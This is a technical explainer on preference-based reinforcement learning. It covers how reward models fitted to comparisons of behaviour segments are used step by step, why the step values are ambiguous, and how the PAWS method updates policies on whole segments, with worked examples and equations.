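# Training on segment comparisons, optimising on single steps: a mismatch in preference-based reinforcement learning

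## How comparisons of segments train a model that is read one step at a time

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. Someone has to write a formula for that reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the formula with a learned model. A person, or a program that stands in for one (an oracle), picks the better of two pieces of recorded behaviour. The model learns from many such choices to score behaviour, and the agent then learns to earn high scores from the model.

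People usually compare short segments of behaviour, and the reward model is trained so that its total scores for those segments follow the order people prefer. Most algorithms that train the agent, however, need a score for each step, which they take from the same model. A model can rank the segments correctly and still score individual steps badly.

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives reasons why hand-written rewards go wrong. A cleaning robot that earns reward when its camera shows no dirt may cover the dirt up. In cancer treatment, a designer would want the patient's death to count as infinitely bad, but an infinite penalty breaks the usual algorithms, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite one. Comparisons spare the designer such choices, because the judge says only which behaviour is better, not by how much.

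### States, steps and advantages

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. For a robot arm, it might include the angles of the joints and the position of the object in front of it. An action is what the agent does in that state, such as sending a command to the motors. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, now usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. A step is one state together with the action the agent took in it. A trajectory is all the steps of an episode, from start to end, and a segment is a short stretch of consecutive steps from a trajectory.

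A reward is a number for one step. Adding up the rewards over a trajectory gives the return, often with a discount that makes later rewards count for less; adding them up over a segment gives the partial return. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the return that the agent can expect from that state onwards if it keeps to its policy. Fix the first action as well, and the expected return becomes $Q(s,a)$. The difference between the two is the advantage, which OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, a teaching text, defines for a policy $\pi$ as

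$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

If the expected return from a robot arm's current position is 5, and closing the gripper now would raise it to 8, then closing the gripper has an advantage of 3.

Some preference-based methods learn a reward, which measures a step by itself, and others learn an advantage, which also includes what the step leads to. Both are functions that take one state and one action and return one number. The term "utility model" covers both, and a "step value" is the number the model returns for one step. Wirth and colleagues distinguish "utility" from "reward" because the learned function need not recover what the expert had in mind, as long as it makes the same policy best.

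Much of this work happens offline. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines offline learning as training on a dataset collected once, with no contact between the policy and the environment until training ends. This suits robots, hospitals and cars, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, but it also prevents the agent from trying an action to learn whether a high score for it was a mistake.

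### From comparisons to a policy

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes the current standard offline pipeline. An algorithm cuts fixed-length segments from trajectories without rewards and groups the segments in pairs. A judge then picks the better segment in each pair or declares a tie.

Then comes the fit. The utility model $u_\phi$, a neural network with parameters $\phi$, gives a step value to each of the $N$ steps in a segment $\sigma$, and their sum is the segment's score:

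$$U_\phi(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} u_\phi(s_t, a_t).$$

The Bradley-Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that the judge prefers the first segment:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp U_\phi(\sigma^1)}{\exp U_\phi(\sigma^1) + \exp U_\phi(\sigma^2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left[U_\phi(\sigma^1) - U_\phi(\sigma^2)\right]\right)}.$$

Only the difference between the scores counts. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the judge's actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

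$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(\sigma_i^{+} \succ \sigma_i^{-})$$

over $n$ comparisons, where $\sigma_i^{+}$ is the segment that the judge preferred and $\sigma_i^{-}$ the other one. A lead of 2 in the right direction contributes 0.13 to the sum and the same lead in the wrong direction 2.13, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly do most of the work. Each correction raises the score of the preferred segment and lowers that of its rival. Because the step values enter only through their sum, the loss pushes equally hard on every step of a segment.

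Once the model is fitted, the pipeline uses it to assign a value to each step in the dataset. An off-the-shelf offline algorithm then trains the policy on the labelled steps, treating each value as if it were a reward from the environment.

During the fit, a step's value matters only as one term in a sum of $N$, but from the labelling on, each value is used on its own. The code doesn't mark this change, because in the plain version of the recipe the network takes one state and one action as input in both stages. It can therefore return a value for a single step, even though no comparison ever tested that value by itself.

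How an algorithm uses the trained model depends on whether the model's outputs represent advantages or rewards. The algorithm can weight the action at each step directly by its advantage, but it must first sum rewards, and these sums differ from the segment totals used in training. For example, the basic policy-gradient method in the tutorial by Levine and colleagues weights the action at step $t$ by the sum of discounted rewards from $t$ to the end of the trajectory, minus a baseline. This sum can start in the middle of a segment and run far past its end, so errors that cancelled out in the segment's total may not cancel here.

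### Why judges compare segments

If judges compared single steps, training would match use and the gap would vanish. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) point this out in *PAWS*, which proposes updating the policy on whole segments, but they add that a single step gives too little context for a reliable judgement. For example, one frame of a robot arm above a button does not show whether the arm is about to press the button or drift past it.

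Wirth and colleagues describe the same difficulty in terms of whether the expert or the algorithm has the harder task. To say which of two actions is better in a given state, an expert must know where each one leads in the long run. The algorithm then only needs to pick the preferred action in every state. When the expert compares trajectories instead, she can judge the outcomes she sees, but the algorithm has to work out which steps led to her preference, a problem known as temporal credit assignment.

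Whole trajectories, however, take a long time to watch. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people clips of one to two seconds, and estimated that comparing full trajectories takes people about ten times as long per comparison. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, give the example of driving, where a trajectory can last for hours. They also note that when the judge only says which segment is better, many comparisons of short segments give the learner more information than a few comparisons of long ones, even if the total length is the same. But segments can also be too short. The error bound they derive for their algorithm has a trade-off in segment length, and in a small experiment they got worse results at both extremes.

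Two segments seldom begin in the same state, so a judge may prefer one only because it started from a better position. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle trajectories from different starting states. Christiano and colleagues compared clips of this kind anyway, and their agents learned.

### How the recipe became standard

The survey by Wirth, Akrour, Neumann and Fürnkranz sorted the field by what an algorithm learns from the comparisons. Some algorithms learn a policy directly. Others learn a preference model, which predicts which of two actions the expert would choose in a given state. A third group learns a utility function, which assigns a number to behaviour, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then optimises the policy for it.

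In their section on temporal credit assignment, Wirth and colleagues describe several ways to handle the problem. Some methods have the expert compare states by their long-term prospects, which leaves the assignment to the expert. Others score only the trajectory as a whole, for instance by the share of its states that fall in each region of the state space, and never divide the score among steps. Reward-based methods do divide it, into a sum of step values, which lets them use any standard algorithm. To do so, they must assume that each step's contribution to the expert's judgement depends only on the current state and action. Wirth and colleagues warn that the division becomes error-prone if the expert reacts to something the state leaves out. They also describe a shortcut from 2013, in which two of them assumed that every step contributed equally to a trajectory's return. This reduced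 the number of comparisons the algorithm needed, but many tasks do not fit the assumption.

Christiano and colleagues used the reward-based approach with deep neural networks, and their method became the standard one. Their system ran three processes in parallel. The policy gathered trajectories and trained to maximise the predicted rewards. The system picked pairs of clips and sent them to a person to compare. The reward network trained on all the answers so far, using the Bradley-Terry loss on the predicted rewards summed over each clip. To allow for mistakes, they assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random. An average comparison took a person three to five seconds, so a whole experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

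On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on a reward learned from 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from an oracle they did slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. Step values learned by comparing segment sums can therefore be good enough to train on. But new comparisons kept correcting the reward model as these agents' behaviour changed, which doesn't happen in offline learning. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any.

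They also trained the reward network on comparisons of single steps instead of segments, on the robotics tasks only, with 700 oracle labels and results averaged over five runs. The paper plots the results as learning curves without a table of scores, but it reports large differences in performance and says that single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons to do as well as clips. Longer clips helped more per comparison but less per frame.

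An oracle supplied those labels, so people's difficulty in judging a single frame cannot explain the result. The amount of data probably can, since 700 pairs of single steps contain 1,400 steps, and 700 pairs of clips contain many times more. Comparing single steps removes the mismatch between training and use, but it requires many more labels. The experiment did not measure how much learning from clips harms the network's step values.

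*PrefO2O* (October 2026), a method for carrying preferences over from offline to online training, still starts from the same sum and loss. Some researchers doubt that people judge a segment by its partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes a regret model based on the best policy's advantages, but that model also adds up one number per step.

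In a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Taranovic and colleagues argue that earlier work had largely overlooked this mismatch, which they call "distribution shift". In offline learning, that phrase already means that the trained policy strays from the states and actions in the data, so "training-use mismatch" is less confusing. Researchers have responded by updating the policy on whole segments, by keeping the step values but improving them, or by training the policy directly on the comparisons. They still dispute how much the lack of step-level feedback hurts learning in theory, why segment updates do better in experiments, and whether language models, which learn word by word from judgements of whole responses, have the same problem.

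## Why a correct ranking of segments leaves the step values open

Taranovic and colleagues use "distribution shift" for two problems with different causes. The first is ambiguity. Many sets of step values add up to the same segment totals and so fit the comparisons equally well, and training can end at any of them. The second is input shift, which affects only networks that compute a step's value from the whole segment, because they may give the same step a different value when the rest of the input changes.

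Taranovic and colleagues trained networks of both kinds. Their multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network, scores each state-action pair separately in both training and use, so it is subject to ambiguity but not to input shift. Taranovic and colleagues argue that the problem comes from an inconsistency between training and use, not merely from missing step-level labels. For the perceptron, though, the only inconsistency is that the optimiser uses the outputs one by one, which would do no harm if the comparisons had determined their values.

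Their other model is a Transformer, which processes a whole sequence together. It takes up to 64 steps, with a learned code for each position, and the value it returns for one step can depend on all the others. Taranovic and colleagues trained it on 64-step segments. The average success rate was 78.2% when they updated the policy with full segments and 64.3% when they used eight-step pieces, although shorter pieces also change the update itself.

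*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) reduces the input shift but does not remove it. Its model computes the reward at position $t$ from the first $t$ steps of the segment, then scores the segment by a weighted sum of these rewards, with weights that depend on the whole segment. To label a step for the policy optimiser, the method feeds the model the $H$ steps ending at that step, where $H$ is the segment length, and keeps only the final reward. The input has the same length as in training, but a step that came tenth in a training segment got its reward from ten steps and now gets it from $H$. The labelling also drops the weights, so a reward that hardly affected the segment's score because its weight was near zero now counts in full.

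Their agents still did well. On four maze-navigation datasets, where the researchers made the comparisons themselves, the agents averaged 49 points, compared with 20 for agents trained with a network that scored each pair alone and 59 for agents trained on the true reward. Agents can therefore perform well despite input shift, and the extra context may do more good than harm.

### A two-step example

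Ambiguity affects both kinds of network, as a two-step episode shows. At each step the agent chooses a good action or a bad one, and the first choice doesn't affect the second state. The good action is worth 2 at step one and 1 at step two, and the bad action is always worth 0. The segment good-good therefore earns 3, good-bad 2, bad-good 1 and bad-bad 0.

Suppose the dataset contains only good-good and bad-bad. A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model compares them many times and prefers good-good in 95% of cases, which tells the learner that the two totals differ by 3. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the learned values of the good actions, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ those of the bad ones, the fit requires only that

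$$(g_1 + g_2) - (b_1 + b_2) = 3.$$

The true values satisfy this equation, but so do $g_1 = -1$ and $g_2 = 4$ with both bad actions at 0, and the loss is the same. With these values, an agent that picks the higher-valued action at each step chooses bad at step one, because 0 is greater than −1, and good at step two, so it earns 1 instead of 3. An agent that copied the better segment would earn 3 without any step values.

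Adding good-bad and bad-good to the data rules out the false values, which put good-bad at −1, below bad-bad, although the judge prefers good-bad to bad-bad 88% of the time. The agent needs only the differences $g_1 - b_1$ and $g_2 - b_2$. Comparing good-bad with bad-bad shows that the first is 2, and comparing bad-good with bad-bad shows that the second is 1.

Those two comparisons never involve good-good, so the learner does not need that segment. With only good-bad, bad-good and bad-bad in the data, it still recovers the right differences, chooses good twice and earns 3, whereas copying the best recorded segment would earn 2. Its plan combines the first step of one segment with the second step of another, which depends on the assumption that step values add up. If the two good actions interfered with each other, these data would not show it.

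Even when the data contain only the comparison of good-good with bad-bad, which leaves the step values ambiguous, the learner may still choose the right actions. Suppose the utility model is a table with one entry for each state-action pair, all starting at zero, and gradient descent adjusts the entries. Each update changes the entries for both steps of a segment by the same amount, so the table settles at 0.75 for each good action and −0.75 for each bad one. The gap between good and bad is then 1.5 at both steps, whereas the true gaps are 2 and 1, but the agent still chooses good twice and earns 3. However, this even split would also raise the value of a mistake if the better segment contained one that the worse segment lacked.

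### Which ambiguities are harmless

According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), ambiguity about the reward function is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome. If the purpose is only to find a good policy, those reward functions need to agree only on which policies are best. All four sets of step values below give good-good a lead of 3 over bad-bad, but one of them leads to the wrong policy.

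| Step values | Good, step 1 | Bad, step 1 | Good, step 2 | Bad, step 2 | Actions chosen | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | good, good | 3 |
| False | −1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | bad, good | 1 |
| Even split | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 | −0.75 | good, good | 3 |
| Shaped | −1 | −3 | 4 | 3 | good, good | 3 |

The shaped values have the same −1 and 4 for the good actions as the false ones. The difference is that they subtract 3 from both actions at step one and add 3 to both actions at step two, so the choice at each step stays the same. This is a case of potential-based shaping, which replaces a reward $r$ by

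$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $\Phi$ any function that gives each state a number and terminal states zero. In the example, $\Phi$ is −3 for the second state and zero elsewhere. Without discounting, the added terms cancel along a trajectory, except for the potentials of its first and last states. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are best.

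Shaping also explains why a model meant to learn rewards can still work when it learns advantages instead. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that the best policy's advantage function is a shaped version of the true reward, where each state's potential is its value under that policy. If people judge segments by regret, the standard fit approximates this advantage function. An optimiser that uses the exact advantage function as its reward still finds the best policies.

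Adding a constant $c$ to every step value adds $cN$ to the score of every segment of length $N$, so the constant cancels in every comparison between segments of equal length. It also leaves the best policy unchanged if all episodes have the same length, but it can change the best policy if the agent can end an episode early. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If 2 is added to every step value, the agent gains 1 point per step, so its best plan is never to reach the goal. Every comparison result has the same probability under both reward functions.

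Knox and colleagues observed the effect in 90 small grid worlds, using artificial preferences based on regret. They compared choosing the action with the highest learned value in each state, which adding a constant to every value cannot affect, with treating the learned values as rewards. The two methods gave different results in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the direction of the difference depended as predicted on loops, which are routes that return to their starting state. If some loop had a positive learned total, the agent that treated the values as rewards could repeat it forever. When all loops had negative totals, it ended the episode as soon as doing so gave the highest total. Extending segments past the end of the episode, with a true reward of zero for the extra steps, reduced the arbitrary constant but did not eliminate it. Taranovic and colleagues removed early endings from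 their locomotion tasks, so every episode lasts 250 steps and their results on those tasks cannot show this kind of failure.

Enough comparisons of the right kind remove all harmful ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a judge follows the Bradley-Terry model and compares all possible fragments of trajectories, the answers determine the reward of every possible transition. These fragments include single steps and empty fragments, which score zero and so fix the additive constant. Comparisons of full trajectories leave undetermined only some shaping and the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach. Both results assume unlimited data. They leave open what happens when fragments have a minimum and a maximum length, as they do in practice.

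The proofs also depend on the judge's mistakes. In the two-step example, the learner could tell that the totals differed by 3 because the judge chose the worse segment 5% of the time. A judge who always picks the higher total reveals only the order. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* describes a choice between a safe action that earns 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is the better choice if the win is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. In both cases, an infallible judge ranks the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last.

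Even when nothing is random, comparisons of fixed-length segments can fail to show which route is better. Suppose an agent can leave a maze in one step with a penalty of 10, or in two steps that each have the same smaller penalty. An infallible judge who compares single steps prefers a step from the two-step route whether its penalty is 1 or 9, but that route is better only if the penalty per step is less than 5.

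### What turns ambiguity into harm

In robot control, states are continuous and almost never repeat exactly, so the learner has to learn a separate value for nearly every step. Taranovic and colleagues gave their learners 50 or 500 comparisons, each between two 64-step segments. Fifty comparisons cover up to 6,400 steps but provide at most 50 conditions on their values.

The longer the segments, the less one comparison determines the step values. Two segments of $N$ distinct steps have $2N$ step values between them, and these can change in $2N-1$ independent ways without changing the difference between the segments' totals. When each segment is a single step, the only such change is adding the same constant to both values. With 64-step segments there are 127 independent changes, and most of them can change which steps get high values.

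More comparisons help only if they separate steps that otherwise occur together. Ten thousand more comparisons of good-good with bad-bad would measure the gap of 3 more precisely but would not show how to divide it between the steps. Taranovic and colleagues recorded their data from four versions of a policy, ranging from poor to expert, and say that the quality of actions in such data is correlated over time. A segment tends to be good or bad throughout, as in the example. Other researchers take an expert's actions and add random noise to each one separately, which mixes good and bad steps within a segment. Taranovic and colleagues expect step-by-step weights to do better on such data, so how much the ambiguity matters can depend on how the data is recorded.

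Where comparisons leave step values undetermined, a neural network gives similar values to similar steps. This can resolve ambiguity, because a step in one segment then provides evidence about a similar step in another. But the network can also learn the wrong explanation for the preferences. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks on 52,326 comparisons of trajectories for each of three simulated robot tasks. On new pairs of trajectories from the same source, the networks picked the better one 93% to 98% of the time. Yet policies trained on the learned rewards reached a target in only 10% of attempts, fed a patient in 60% and scratched an itch in 1%, compared with 83%, 99% and 97% for policies trained on the true rewards.

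In nearly all the recordings of the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. Both shrink as a spoon in front of the face approaches the mouth, so the network ranked the recorded trajectories correctly. But the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot learned to move the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speeds of the joints, greatly improved its performance.

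Poor optimisation doesn't explain these failures, because the learned rewards scored the failed policies above the successful ones. But comparing totals was not necessarily the cause. A network trained on single-step labels from the same recordings might also have failed to distinguish signed difference from distance. The policies also trained by trial and error, which took them into states absent from the recordings. An offline algorithm that keeps to recorded actions would be less likely to move the spoon behind a person's head. The experiment does show that accuracy on new comparisons is a poor check on step values, since some of Tien and colleagues' networks had more than 99% accuracy and still produced bad policies.

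### How policy optimisers use a wrong step value

Implicit Q-Learning, an offline algorithm that Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, combines the two common ways of turning step values into a policy. Kim and colleagues trained their agents with it, and Taranovic and colleagues used it as a baseline. It first estimates the long-run values $Q$ and $V$ from the rewards. It then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, with an exponential weight on each:

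$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = -\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))\big)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)\right].$$

As $\beta$ increases, the policy goes from imitating all the actions in the data almost equally to concentrating on those with the highest estimated advantage.

The exponential magnifies errors. If both actions are equally common in the data, the odds of choosing good over bad are $e^{\beta d}$, where $d$ is the difference between their estimated advantages. At step one of the example, the true difference of 2 gives good a probability of 88% when $\beta$ is 1. The false difference of −1 lowers that to 27%, or to 5% when $\beta$ is 3. Errors in opposite directions don't balance out either. At a $\beta$ of 3, overrating a step by 1 multiplies its weight by about 20, while underrating it by 1 divides the weight by about 20, so a few overrated steps can dominate the training.

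The estimates of $Q$ and $V$ come from bootstrapping, which means that the algorithm fits its estimate for one state partly to its own estimate for the next. In the notation of *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025), the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_Q = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_V = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|\alpha - \mathbf{1}_{x<0}|\,x^2\right],$$

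with $x = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}_{x<0}$ is 1 when $x$ is negative and 0 otherwise. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the highest $Q$ among the recorded actions.

A wrong step value enters $Q$ at its own step, then $V$ for that state, and then $Q$ one step earlier. With the false values in the example, no discount and $\alpha$ close to 1, the second state gets a value of 4 instead of 1. At step one, the good action gets $-1 + 4 = 3$ and the bad one $0 + 4 = 4$, so the policy still chooses the bad one. The inflated 4 is added to both actions, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, but it raises the first state's estimated value to 4, though no sequence of actions earns more than 3.

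In longer tasks, an error can affect much earlier steps. Taranovic and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99 for this baseline, so an error can keep about 60% of its size after passing back through 50 steps. They set $\alpha$ to 0.7, so the loss for $V$ puts more than twice as much weight on an action whose $Q$ lies above $V$ as on one the same distance below. Overrated actions therefore raise $V$ more than underrated ones lower it.

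Bootstrapping can also correct an error. Suppose the good first action opens a door and the bad one leaves it shut, so the second state depends on the first action. The data still contain only good-good and bad-bad segments. The recorded second action has a learned value of 4 behind the open door and 0 in front of the shut one. The good first action now gets $-1 + 4 = 3$ and the bad one gets $0 + 0 = 0$, so the policy chooses correctly. The errors of −3 and +3 lie on the same path and cancel, because the false values for the recorded steps are now a shaped version of the true ones. An optimiser that treats the same numbers as advantages doesn't add them up, so it still chooses the bad action at step one.

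## The case for updating the policy on whole segments

The false step values −1 and 4 cause errors in an algorithm that uses them separately, but they add up to 3, the correct total for good-good. An algorithm that used only the totals would not be affected. Taranovic and colleagues take this approach in PAWS (Preference Learning with Advantage-Weighted Segments), where they both train and use their model on whole segments.

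The first stage is the usual Bradley-Terry fit of segment scores $U_\phi(\sigma)$, with a perceptron or a Transformer as the utility model. Taranovic and colleagues treat the step values as advantages because they accept the view that people judge segments by regret. PAWS departs from the standard pipeline in the second stage, which trains the policy. It first computes how often each recorded segment would occur if the agent behaved better, then fits a policy to the segments in those proportions.

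### From segment scores to a policy

Let $p_D(\sigma)$ be the distribution from which the recorded segments come. PAWS looks for a distribution $p$ with a higher average score that stays close to the data:

$$\max_p \int p(\sigma)\,U_\phi(\sigma)\,d\sigma \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_D) \le \epsilon, \quad \int p(\sigma)\,d\sigma = 1.$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_D) = \int p \log (p/p_D)\,d\sigma$, measures how far $p$ has moved from $p_D$. It is zero when the two are equal and infinite if $p$ includes segments that $p_D$ never produces. The bound $\epsilon$ therefore keeps the search close to the recorded behaviour.

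The problem has an exact solution. Attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to the KL bound and another, $\nu$, to the condition that probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to $p(\sigma)$ to zero gives

$$U_\phi(\sigma) - \lambda \log\frac{p(\sigma)}{p_D(\sigma)} - \lambda - \nu = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p^*(\sigma) \propto p_D(\sigma)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{U_\phi(\sigma)}{\lambda}\right).$$

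Each segment's weight is its frequency in the data multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If one segment scores $\lambda$ more than another, its factor is about 2.7 times as large.

An agent cannot choose segments, though. It chooses actions, and the environment determines the states that follow. PAWS therefore looks for the policy $\pi_\theta$ whose own distribution of segments, $p_\theta$, comes closest to $p^*$, by minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta)$. The log-probability of a segment under a policy is a sum with one term for the first state, one for each transition and one for each action. Only the action terms depend on $\theta$, so the others drop out and the method needs no model of the environment. What remains is

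$$\max_\theta \sum_i w_i \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_t^i \mid s_t^i), \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(\frac{U_\phi(\sigma_i)}{\lambda}\right).$$

This is weighted imitation. The policy learns to repeat the recorded actions, and all the actions in a segment carry the same weight. Implicit Q-Learning's policy loss has the same form, with $\beta$ in place of $1/\lambda$, but it weights each action separately. PAWS also avoids bootstrapping, so an error at one state doesn't spread to earlier ones.

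In the two-step example with only good-good and bad-bad in the data, a $\lambda$ of 1 gives the two segments weights in the ratio 20 to 1. The policy then chooses the good action 95% of the time at both steps. All four sets of step values in the earlier table lead to this same policy, because each gives good-good a total 3 higher than bad-bad. Adding a constant to every step value also leaves the policy unchanged, as long as all segments have the same length, since it multiplies every weight by the same factor.

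Giving every step in a segment the same weight is a drawback when the segment mixes good and bad actions, as Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the data contain good-bad, bad-good and bad-bad in equal numbers, with correct scores of 2, 1 and 0. With $\lambda$ at 1, the weights are 7.4, 2.7 and 1. The policy chooses good 67% of the time at step one but only 24% of the time at step two, because the bad action that ends the best segment gets that segment's high weight. No value of $\lambda$ makes good the more likely action at step two. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the policy converges on good-bad and scores 2, whereas an agent with the correct step values would choose good twice and score 3. Taranovic and colleagues suggest learning a separate adjustment for each step within a segment, but leave this to future work.

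The comparisons don't fully determine the segment totals either. Taranovic and colleagues followed a sampling scheme in which each segment appears in only one comparison, which Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) call sparse in *Contrastive Preference Learning*. A comparison constrains the difference between the two segments' scores, but not how those scores rank against the scores in other pairs. Suppose that the winner should lead by 3 in each of two pairs. Scores of 3 and 0 in both pairs fit, but so do scores of 13 and 10 in the first pair and 3 and 0 in the second. With the latter scores and a $\lambda$ of 1, the loser of the first pair gets about 1,100 times the weight of the winner of the second. The network has to put all the pairs on one scale by generalising from similar steps. So although PAWS doesn't have to divide a total among steps, it still relies on scores that the comparisons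 only partly determine.

### The older method behind it

PAWS adapts a method for choosing policies that Peters, Mülling and Altün developed for ordinary rewards in *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (2010). They wanted to prevent greedy policy improvement from discarding useful experience. They warn, for example, that a policy chosen purely for its return will avoid states where the agent has so far tried only bad actions, even if a good action exists there. Like PAWS, their method maximises reward within a KL bound, which yields exponential weights. But it applies the weights to single state-action pairs, because Peters and colleagues wanted to use every recorded step independently.

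Peters and colleagues also require that the policy and the environment be able to produce the new mix of states. This constraint introduces a value function $V$. The quantity in the exponent then takes the form of an advantage, which is the reward plus the expected value of the next state, minus the value of the current one.

PAWS has no such constraint. If segments that begin in a favourable state score higher, the improved mix will contain more of them, although no policy can choose where a segment begins. The actions in those segments then get extra weight because of the starting state. True advantages would prevent this, because they already subtract the value of the state. But the Bradley-Terry fit doesn't force a network's outputs to be the advantages of any policy. Hejna and colleagues raise a similar objection to learning an advantage function this way, noting that its values must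 be consistent with one another across actions and states, which is hard to enforce on a large network.

Weighting a whole sequence is also an older idea than PAWS. *Inferring Smooth Control* (Watson and Peters, 2022) describes an episodic form of relative entropy policy search, which weights an entire sequence of actions by the exponential of its return. PAWS applies such weights to segments from a fixed dataset, using scores learned from comparisons in place of known returns.

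### How many segments should count

The multiplier $\lambda$ determines how selective the update is. A very large $\lambda$ gives all segments nearly the same weight, so the policy imitates bad behaviour along with good. If $\lambda$ is very small, the policy learns from only a handful of top-scoring segments, and if the model has overrated one of them, there are too few others to offset the error.

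In relative entropy policy search, the user picks the bound $\epsilon$, and the algorithm finds the matching $\lambda$ by minimising

$$g(\lambda) = \lambda\epsilon + \lambda \log \int p_D(\sigma)\exp\!\left(\frac{U_\phi(\sigma)}{\lambda}\right)d\sigma.$$

A good $\epsilon$ is hard to guess, however, because it depends on the number of action dimensions and on the amount of data. Taranovic and colleagues instead set the effective sample size,

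$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2},$$

where $q_i$ is the share of the total weight that goes to segment $i$. The algorithm then searches for the $\lambda$ that comes closest to the target. If all $K$ segments have equal weights, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is $K$. If one segment has almost all the weight, it is close to 1.

The measure comes from importance sampling, which draws samples from one distribution and reweights them to represent another. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace it to a 1992 report by Augustine Kong. The measure is meant to approximate how many direct draws from the second distribution would give an equally precise estimate. That number can be far smaller than the number of samples drawn. In an example from the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), only about three of ten million samples get any weight.

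The four segments in the two-step example have correct scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. At a $\lambda$ of 1, their weights are 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03 as shares of the total. The squares of these shares add up to 0.48, so the effective sample size is 2.1.

| $\lambda$ | Good-good | Good-bad | Bad-good | Bad-bad | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 28% | 20% | 14% | 3.5 |
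| 1 | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 12% | 2% | 0.2% | 1.3 |

The percentages are each segment's share of the total weight. A user who wanted half of the four segments to count would set the target to 2, and the search would return a $\lambda$ of about 0.94.

Watson and Peters had already proposed this rule for planning robot movements. They also show that fixing the effective sample size is approximately equivalent to bounding the Rényi-2 divergence, which is related to the KL divergence. For $K$ segments with equal starting weights, the KL divergence is at most $\ln(K/n_{\text{eff}})$. Setting the effective sample size to 10% of the segments therefore keeps the KL divergence at or below about 2.3, however many dimensions the actions have.

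With 500 comparisons and a target of 10%, segments from about 50 comparisons contribute meaningfully to the update. With 50 comparisons, the same target leaves the equivalent of five comparisons, or ten segments. Taranovic and colleagues tried six targets between 5% and 50% on three manipulation tasks, with five random seeds. The policy did best at a target of 10% with 500 comparisons, but at a much higher target with 50. They conclude that an absolute number of segments might be a better target than a percentage.

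They nevertheless used 10% for all the manipulation tasks in their main benchmark and 30% for all the locomotion tasks. This choice probably hurt PAWS's performance with only 50 comparisons. With 500, the choice may have helped a little, because the three tasks on which 10% worked best are also part of the benchmark.

The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it does not measure whether the best segments received the highest weights. Elvira and colleagues point out that it also ignores how varied the samples are, and counts many equally weighted copies of one sample as many samples. Recordings from a single policy can be very similar, so an effective sample size of ten may represent much less variety in behaviour than ten distinct segments would.

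### The main benchmark

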